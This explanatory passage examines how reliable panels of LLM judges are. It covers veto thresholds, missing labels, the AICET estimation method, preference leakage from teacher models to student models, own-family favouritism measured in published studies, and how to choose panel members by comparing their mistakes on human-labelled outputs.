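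The researchers set the threshold at four objections because that number gave the best estimates of how many of a model's comments were valid. The largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. The estimate can be accurate even when the rule filters poorly, because wrongly passed and wrongly rejected comments offset each other. Among 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, the rule passes 52 invalid comments and rejects 42 valid ones, so the panel estimates that 93.5% are valid when 92.5% are. The invalid share among the comments that pass falls only from 7.5% to 5.5%. Finding the right threshold took human labels, and another task may need a different one.

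The judges failed to return a usable label 9.7% of the time, and the majority rule counted each missing label against the comment. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points until the researchers recovered most of the missing labels. The minority veto was hardly affected because it treats a missing label as no objection. That is reasonable for a benchmark of mostly good outputs, but a safety check should rerun the judge when a label is missing.

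To improve the estimates, the researchers fit every judge's catch and false-alarm rates together with every model's share of valid comments, using human labels as an anchor. The largest error of this method, AICET, is 1.2 points with the labels and 15.8 without them. AICET assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model, which the veto's results give some reason to doubt. If the veto's average rates had held for GPT-4's comments, 13.5% of which were invalid, the error for GPT-4 would have been about 5 points, well above the reported maximum of 2.8.

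### Judges related to the checked model

A panel can also be biased because its members are related to the model they check. Developers often train a small "student" model on text that a larger model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the larger model favours its student when acting as a judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

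The leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher judges than when the other student's teacher does. If a student wins a share *a* of its comparisons under its own teacher and a share *b* under the other teacher, its bias is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). The score is the average of the two students' biases. Win rates of 60% and 40% give a score of 20%. The scores in the table are averages over two benchmarks.

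| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama hardly differed in how they judged each other's students, which suggests that models from different companies can have similar preferences. The score doesn't identify which judge in a pair is biased. Leakage increased with the share of a student's training data that came from the teacher, and it was greatest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up surface features such as formatting.

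*Who Judges Matters* examines a looser relationship, in which the judge and the answering model belong to the same family but the judge never sees its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, judges from four open families compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

To measure favouritism, the researchers keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Comparing how often a judge picks its own family's answers with how often it picks other families' answers does not separate favouritism from quality, and neither does a raw self-preference rate. In the table, "support" is the share of comparisons a family's answers win, with ties and contradictory verdicts counted as half.

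| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Uncorrected gap | Other judges' support for the same family | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |

After the correction, Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally, although Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair without it. The average corrected gap is 6.7 points, but part of that comes from other judges favouring their own families over the family of the judge being measured. Own-family support averaged 55.1%, about 5 points above an even split.

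The preference remained when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on a sample of the pairs. It shrank by 61% when they adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, which fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference. They caution that this figure is not the share of the preference caused by familiarity. The judges also contradicted themselves on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Those pairs count as ties, which may hide some further favouritism.

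A panel in which one judge shared a model family with one of the two answering models reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families on 18.5% of pairs. Some of that difference would arise from any change of judges, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

### Choosing the members

A panel can correct errors peculiar to one member, such as a miscount or a preference for its own family's style, but it can't supply a fact that every member lacks. A judge's developer is a poor guide to which errors it shares with other judges. In Kohli's tests, judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs on MNLI were all from different developers. Choosing judges from outside the checked model's family is still a sensible guard against favouritism.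 It is harder to avoid judges that the checked model learned from, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

A developer can choose panel members better by comparing their mistakes on outputs that people have labelled. Suppose that, of 100 bad outputs, judge A misses 30; judge B misses 30, including 25 that A misses; and judge C misses 40, including 10 that A misses. If either judge in a pair can veto an output, A and B together miss 25 and A and C together miss 10, so C is the better partner for A even though it misses more than B on its own. The developer also has to count how many good outputs each candidate would newly reject, because a judge that rejected everything would share no misses with A.

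Giving judges different evidence may make their verdicts differ more than using different models does. If only one of three judges has the paracetamol leaflet, the other two can outvote it from memory, so either that judge needs a veto or all three need the leaflet. Kohli's results also support sending split verdicts to a person, because on MNLI the panel was right on only 63.1% of them, compared with 90.9% of unanimous ones.

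Two judges are a reasonable start, since the gains from adding more shrink quickly. Before adding a third, a developer should compare the panel with its best member on the same labelled outputs. If the panel does no better, the developer should spend the money on that one judge, or on better evidence for it.
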